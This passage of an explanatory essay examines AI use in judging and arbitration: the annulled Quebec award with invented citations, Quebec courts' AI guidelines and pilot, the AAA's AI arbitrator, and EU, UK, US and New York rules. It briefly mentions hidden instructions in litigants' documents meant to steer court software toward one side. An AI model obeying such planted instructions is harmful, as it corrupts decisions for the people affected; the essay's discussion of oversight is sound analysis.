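| An arbitral award accepting a 30-day limit in a contract | No such award; a decision with a similar number concerns a limit set by the Labour Code |

The award mentioned other cases only where it summarised the parties' arguments. Santé Québec, which had taken over the health service, objected that nobody had presented expert evidence of AI use. Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that the citations demonstrably did not lead to any source.

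Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover while writing that their first impression was wrong. An arbitrator must also keep his deliberations secret, and entering the case into an outside tool may reveal them. Sheehan quoted the maxim "he who decides must hear" and explained that only the person who will decide can truly hear a party. Like the US Supreme Court in 1936, he allowed help, including from researchers, clerks and translators, provided that the decision-maker remains responsible for the drafting.

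Sheehan found that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". He set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no state court seems to have annulled an award drafted by AI before.

### Delegation or false authorities?

Lawyers disagree about why the court annulled the award. Dubreuille (2026), in *No Delegation of Judgment*, thinks the court penalised the delegation of a decision and that AI was incidental. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* also treats the case as "a basic sub-delegation issue", since the parties had appointed the arbitrator and not ChatGPT. Barry Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, calls the false citations the "smoking gun", which makes them proof of the breach rather than the breach itself. Wolters Kluwer gives the citations more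 weight, arguing that AI drafting alone would not have justified annulment if the arbitrator had verified his authorities. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026) also emphasises that the invented cases were central to his reasoning.

The judgment supports the first group's view of the breach, because Sheehan describes it as delegation. But Quebec courts annul an award only for a serious breach of procedure, and they consider how far it affected the result. The false authorities mattered here too, because they were the award's only legal support. A party could reasonably think that the arbitrator would have reconsidered if he had looked them up.

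The false citations in the award are strong evidence that nobody checked the reasons, but weaker evidence that a machine chose the winner. Jeanniot could have decided after the hearing that the notice was too late, then asked a model to write up his conclusion and failed to check the result. The award would have contained the same false citations. Sheehan's argument about writing helps to close this gap in the proof, because in his view an arbitrator who hands over the reasons has handed over part of the decision.

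### Software that only arranges the file

Santé Québec relied on two Federal Court rulings, from 2023 and 2025, about Chinook, a program Canadian immigration officers use to view applications for temporary residence. In both cases, an applicant argued that the use of Chinook had made the decision unfair, and lost because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. Sheehan distinguished the rulings on that ground. He also quoted the immigration department's statement that Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel, uses no AI to make decisions, and that officers always review everything an applicant submits.

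The asylum caseworkers who use the Home Office's summaries also make their own decisions, but some of them may have read only the summary. Under *Morgan*, whether those caseworkers considered the evidence would be a harder question than whether they made the decision. A record showing whether a particular officer opened a particular transcript is stronger evidence on that point than a department's assurance that its staff always read everything.

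### If the authorities had been real

Suppose Jeanniot had asked a model who should win and received a draft that accurately described five real precedents. Suppose he had then checked the citations, agreed with the draft and signed it. If delegation is the breach, he might still have committed it, because checking that a precedent exists isn't the same as deciding what it means for Osman. On Wolters Kluwer's reading, the award would probably stand.

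Sheehan allowed for that result. He wrote that not every award with AI drafting or wrong references should be annulled, and that a court hearing an appeal rather than a request for annulment might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. Accurate reasons would also make it much harder to show that the breach affected the outcome. Even in the actual case, a careful arbitrator might have ruled the same way. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction dispute, and Sheehan rejected the argument that the arbitrator's result was contrary to public policy.

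Borrowing text is not always improper, either. Administrative Law Matters notes that Canadian judges may incorporate the parties' submissions into their decisions, as the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2013. But the other side normally sees those submissions and can answer them. If an arbitrator privately adopts a model's draft containing an argument that nobody made at the hearing, the losing party never gets to respond, which would be unfair even if the argument was sound.

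*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further and argues that some decisions by a machine are unjust even when experts agree that they are right, because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision where life or liberty is at stake. This requirement would apply to many asylum claims but hardly to a bill for empty beds. The paper leaves open what owning a decision involves. An arbitrator seems to own a decision written entirely by a model if she knows the file, considers the alternatives and would defend the result without the draft in front of her, but not if she agrees with the draft because it reads well.

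An outsider could not tell those two arbitrators apart. Jeanniot's award was easy to challenge because the authorities it cited didn't exist, but newer models may be more likely to cite real cases that don't support the point. Five misread precedents in an award would look like ordinary legal errors, which are not a ground for annulment in Quebec. The losing party would then need other evidence of delegation.

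Administrative Law Matters suggests that a court may be justified in lifting the secrecy of deliberations and requiring an explanation, including the prompts, where a decision shows signs of AI use. This conflicts with the spirit of the 1941 ruling, although reading a prompt is less intrusive than cross-examining a judge about her thoughts. The parties could learn a good deal from a prompt log that began "Who should win this case?" or "Correct the spelling in these reasons". But a court would need some sign of AI use before it asked for the log, and an accurate, well-written award might show none.

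## What rules do courts and arbitration bodies use to keep judgment with people?

A Quebec judge annulled the award in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* because of invented cases, but courts can't count on such obvious signs. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect overreliance on AI in a decision without glaring errors. Courts and arbitration bodies have therefore begun to write rules that apply while people are still deciding. Some rules limit the tasks a judge may give to AI, and others let the parties check the AI's work. Lawmakers have also regulated the companies that supply the tools or proposed punishing judges for the results. All of these measures depend on someone being able to notice violations.

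### A list of tasks in Quebec

In March 2026, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited cases that did not exist. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), this created a sense of urgency among the province's judges. In September, Quebec's Court of Appeal and trial courts, including the Superior Court, announced common rules on judges' use of generative AI in *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026).

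The rules themselves, Quebec's courts' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, divide a judge's work into two lists:

| A judge may consider AI for | A judge should not use AI for |
|---|---|
| Correcting, rephrasing or translating text she has written, except draft judgments | Legal reasoning |
| Minor administrative tasks | Analysing the facts, or weighing evidence and credibility |
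| A chronology of facts she has already identified | Deciding who wins |
| A strictly descriptive summary of testimony or a document | Writing any part of the analysis or reasons |
| Finding information in a document she supplies | Finding outside information that could affect the decision and that the parties have not debated |

Under the guidelines, AI may help with "descriptive" selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that a reader can check it against the source. Only the judge may do "normative" selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

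This distinction works for a chronology, because the judge has already chosen the facts, but much less well for a summary. Suppose a witness testifies about a car crash for three hours and mentions once that she had taken off her glasses. A one-page summary could report her main statements accurately and in order but omit the glasses, and the software would in effect have treated that detail as irrelevant. The guidelines require the judge to verify everything against the transcript, the recording or her notes, which should reveal the omission. But they also acknowledge that full verification may cancel out the time saved.

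Other conditions narrow the list of permitted uses. Judges should not give an AI tool their notes on a current case or any confidential or identifying information. They should not submit recordings until the courts have assessed a tool for that purpose. Testimony nearly always identifies somebody, so for now a judge would find it hard to have an AI tool summarise it without breaking the guidelines. The courts also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the software, such as to present one side's case favourably.

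The guidelines are presented as recommendations, although one passage prohibits using AI to determine an outcome or formulate reasons. They set no penalties and do not require judges to disclose their use of AI. Judges can use an optional checklist to consider whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, whether they kept a record of it, and whether their use of AI would withstand a "hypothetical" disclosure. These are good questions, because an early suggestion can easily sway people, but judges answer them alone. If a judge has AI weigh the evidence and then rewrites the result in her own words, nobody else is likely to find out. A party who suspects this can appeal, but will usually have no evidence except mistakes in the judgment.

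### Nine tools and 22 judges

The Superior Court of Québec had already tried building the limits into its software. Under its *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025), the tools were to decline automatically any request from a judge for help with a decision, a draft judgment, an interpretation, a summary of a long text or a legal opinion. The court's *Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a 98-day trial of the tools, from December 2025 to March 2026. The court gave nine specialised tools to 22 of the 42 judges who volunteered. Some tools found articles in statutes such as the Civil Code and reproduced them word for word. Others revised prose, translated, corrected citation formats or helped with computer problems.

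The judges used the tools in 893 sessions, or about three per judge per week. The writing assistant and the translator accounted for 71% of those sessions, so the trial produced much more evidence about polishing and translating than about synthesis. Even so, six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported summarising texts or documents. They may have kept to short texts, or used the writing assistant, which had looser instructions. The court accepts that instructions to the software can't stop a determined user.

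The survey results were mostly favourable:

| Statement | Judges who agreed |
|---|---|
| I would be comfortable continuing to use such tools within a clear framework | 89% |
| The tools were useful without undermining my autonomy or judgment | 84% |
| The responses were reliable enough for preparatory work | 74% |
| The court should offer the tools to all judges | 63% |
| The responses needed significant verification | 47% |
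| The tools sometimes pointed me in a wrong or misleading direction | 21% |

According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), a shorter summary for the public, no judge reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that it had no influence, because people often don't notice what has swayed them. The pathologists who gave up correct answers after seeing an AI estimate presumably thought they were correcting themselves. A judge who asks AI for smoother prose may not notice that it has changed "the witness was probably mistaken" to "the witness was mistaken".

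The participants were also volunteers, who probably liked AI more than their colleagues did, and three of them did not answer the survey. The court had planned a control group but dropped it because the project needed so much staff time. The court acknowledges these limits. To find out whether the tools affect decisions, a court could have judges decide the same closed cases with and without them and compare the results.

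Court staff learned more about mistakes by putting ten test questions to each tool. The citation tool answered nine perfectly, but in a reference to a journal article it invented the author's first name. A judge who checked only the format would miss this small error. Judges' ratings of the tool were 91% positive, and the Superior Court of Québec suggests that users may not notice such errors. Its staff documented fewer than ten hallucinations, or statements the software made up, and the report calls the problem marginal compared with 893 sessions. That comparison understates the problem because the count includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

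Built-in limits can also fail when a supplier changes its product. When the model behind the nine tools moved from GPT-4.0 to GPT-4.1, their behaviour changed so much that the team had to retest them all. According to the full report, this delayed the launch by several weeks, while the public summary places it in the middle of the project. Bugs during the trial forced further retesting. The court has no AI specialist of its own and needs the Ministry of Justice's permission to hire one. It was also reluctant to rely on the ministry for help, because the ministry's choices might then affect what judges saw.

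Neither the ministry nor the court's management could read a judge's conversations with the tools. This protected the judges' independence, for much the same reasons that the US Supreme Court shielded officials from questions about their deliberations. But it also meant that if a tool interpreted a contract when it was not supposed to, only the judge who had asked would know. In April 2026, the court proposed offering the tools to every judge who wanted them. The guidelines of August 2026 are more cautious, stating that no authorised tool is yet in place and that the courts are not encouraging judges to adopt AI.

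### How the AI arbitrator works

Arbitration bodies can give AI a larger role because the parties choose their own procedure. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, introduced its AI arbitrator in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. It handles construction disputes between two parties who argue entirely in writing. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), developers trained it on past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

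The procedure combines checks by the parties with a human signature. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* set out the main steps:

1. One party files a claim and pays $2,500. The other has ten business days to agree to the procedure, and if it refuses, the ordinary arbitration rules apply.
2. The parties take turns to submit arguments, evidence and legal authorities, with ten business days for each submission.
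3. The AI summarises what each party submitted, and that party confirms or corrects the summary. The AI then produces a timeline and summaries of the whole case, and both parties can comment on them.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs.
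6. The parties have ten business days to request corrections of clerical or calculation errors. The arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

The AI also selects the arbitrator from the association's list, though a party can object to someone who is biased or not independent.

Letting the parties to an AI-led arbitration correct the summaries is a safeguard. A builder who claims for 14 days of rain will probably notice if the summary mentions only four. Asylum claimants in Britain can't correct such errors, because they never see the summary of their interview. The parties to the arbitration, however, never see the AI's analyses or its draft award. If the summary correctly gives 14 days but the analysis rejects the claim because the builder sent his notice to the wrong address, he will learn of that argument only from the final award, when it is too late to answer it.

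The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to predict an outcome from one party's documents. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the association hopes that trying the simulator will make parties less sceptical before they commit to the real procedure. A party could use it to test several versions of its case and file the one with the best predicted outcome. This resembles prompt shopping, and the arbitrator wouldn't see the other versions.

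### Does the arbitrator see an answer first?

An arbitrator can easily see the AI's answer before forming her own. She receives an analysis of each issue and then a draft award, and the rules don't require her to write down a view before reading either. She could read the parties' submissions first, but the award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, so she has a reason to start from the analysis.

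Commenting on one issue at a time may help her catch a mistake she would overlook in a polished draft. But it could also gradually commit her to the draft's result, because once she has accepted the AI's analysis of five issues, that result may seem to follow from conclusions she already regards as her own.

The American Arbitration Association's website says that its AI tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Under the association's rules, however, both parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision in the case", which the arbitrator then reviews. *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) described the arbitrator as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the association added "revising as needed" in February 2026. The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of a draft, so the change probably affects how the parties see the arbitrator's role more than what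 the arbitrator may do.

In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin, one of the arbitrators listed for these cases, writes that helping to test the tool in 2025 turned his scepticism into trust. That experience may make him better at spotting the tool's weaknesses. But the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row also had good reason to trust the suggestions, and they then followed many wrong ones.

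There is still little evidence on how the procedure works in practice. Quinn Emanuel report that the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The association nevertheless advertises "early results" of cases finishing 20% to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published in October 2025, before the launch, gave the same figures but attributed them to "early testing". The figures therefore can't have originally come from real awards.

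The association has also made a larger claim about speed. It expects cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. That would be a 40% to 50% reduction. But if the parties and the arbitrator took all the time allowed at each step, a case would last nine weeks from filing, plus the feedback stage, even without a counterclaim or extensions.

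In its descriptions of the tool, the association doesn't report how often arbitrators revise drafts, and a low revision rate alone wouldn't show that the drafts were good. The association could learn more by having half of its arbitrators record a provisional result before they see any AI analysis. Suppose those arbitrators disagree with the AI's result in 20 of 100 cases, while the others change it in five of 100 similar cases. The difference would suggest that seeing the AI's work first had discouraged about 15 changes, but it wouldn't show whether those changes would have been improvements.

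A party who believes that the arbitrator signed the AI's draft without reviewing it would struggle to prove it. Both parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. They can request copies of the case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. They also consented to a preliminary decision by AI, which makes it harder to object that the arbitrator delegated her work. But they did not consent to her skipping the review, so a log showing that she approved the draft within a minute would be strong evidence, if a court could obtain it. Another American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, raises the question of when an arbitrator who uses AI to help draft a decision has outsourced his role.

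### Regulating the suppliers in Europe

Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* questions whether arbitrators can check an AI system's output and still save time. It also notes that the EU's AI Act classifies AI for the administration of justice as high-risk. This category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. It also covers similar systems for arbitration and other private procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The AI arbitrator would almost certainly count as high-risk if the AAA-ICDR offered it in the EU.

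The Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including one that does not materially influence a decision. The exemption can cover narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has already finished, and preparatory tasks. Software that translates or indexes a case file would normally be exempt. A summary of the evidence is harder to classify, because a supplier could call it preparatory even though it might omit a relevant detail, such as the witness's glasses. The supplier makes the first assessment and must document it. It has an interest in reading "preparatory" broadly, because exemption means fewer duties.

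The Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and override it. It also names automation bias and requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of it. An organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Even if a court met all these requirements, a judge could still accept every analysis without opening the case file.

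The Act gives outsiders more ways to detect a problem than Quebec's guidelines do. It requires logs, and a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role. National authorities can fine suppliers and demand documents, but they may not interfere with judges' judicial work. A fine doesn't reopen a case, so a litigant who wants a new decision still has to appeal under national law.

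The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind, until December 2027 at the latest. Whether a court's supplier has to comply yet therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, also has guidelines on generative AI in courts that call for effective human control and traceability.

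### What judges have to disclose

Judges in England and Wales have more freedom to use AI than judges in Quebec. The October 2025 version of their official guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge makes sure the summary is accurate. It recommends against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge can't verify. Judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue. But they don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may never learn that the judge worked from an AI summary of her evidence.

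Interim guidance issued to US federal courts in July 2025 warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and makes users responsible for checking AI output. It recommends that judges consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies. What litigants learn about a judge's use of AI can therefore depend on the court.

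Some courts and tribunals are stricter with the people who appear before them than with their own staff. Since November 2025, Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail (2025), has required litigants who use AI to prepare a document to say so at the top. In a June 2026 survey by Canadian Lawyer, 21 Canadian courts had guidelines on AI for lawyers and litigants, but only three said they had rules for law clerks. Arbitrators face more pressure to disclose their own use of AI. According to Bloomberg Government, the American Arbitration Association's guidance requires them to tell the parties which AI tools they use.

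The secrecy of deliberations is a fair reason to ask judges to disclose less, but it doesn't justify silence about how they read the evidence. An opponent will look for mistakes in a lawyer's document, while a judge's reading may go unchecked unless someone appeals. A judge could state, "AI summarised the transcripts of witnesses 4 to 9, and I read the others in full," without revealing what she thought of any witness. A litigant would then know where to look for omissions. A general statement that AI helped with part of the judgment would be much less useful.

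### New York's proposed penalties

The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes how two US federal judges admitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that they had issued orders with errors from AI. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey blamed invented case law on an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. An order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named the wrong parties and contained allegations that were not in the complaint. A Northwestern University survey released in March 2026 found that more than 60% of responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used such tools weekly or daily.

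New York's court staff may use AI only after training, and they may use only approved tools. In November 2026, State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill that would let judges keep using AI but make it misconduct to issue an order citing "fabricated legal authority", meaning statutes or case law that don't exist. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would determine how culpable the judge was, whether the fabricated citations had affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. The commission can publicly admonish judges or remove them from office. Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session.

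Such breaches would be easy to detect, because any lawyer with a legal database can check whether a case exists. Of these rules, the bill has the most serious consequences for an individual judge. But as the newspaper describes it, the misconduct concerns invented law, so a narrow reading might not cover the invented allegations in an order like Wingate's. The bill would also not cover a judge who let AI weigh the evidence and then confirmed that every case she cited was real. If models invent fewer cases in future, the commission could see fewer breaches even while judges hand more of their reasoning to AI.

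A judge under investigation who had followed Quebec's checklist and kept a dated record of her own analysis could offer it to the commission as evidence that she had thought about the case before consulting any software. The record would not be conclusive, since an LLM could write one in seconds. But a judge who produced a false record would be deceiving the commission, which is far more serious than failing to check a citation. Requiring every judge to hand over such records would be much harder to justify, because it would expose deliberations that courts have long protected.
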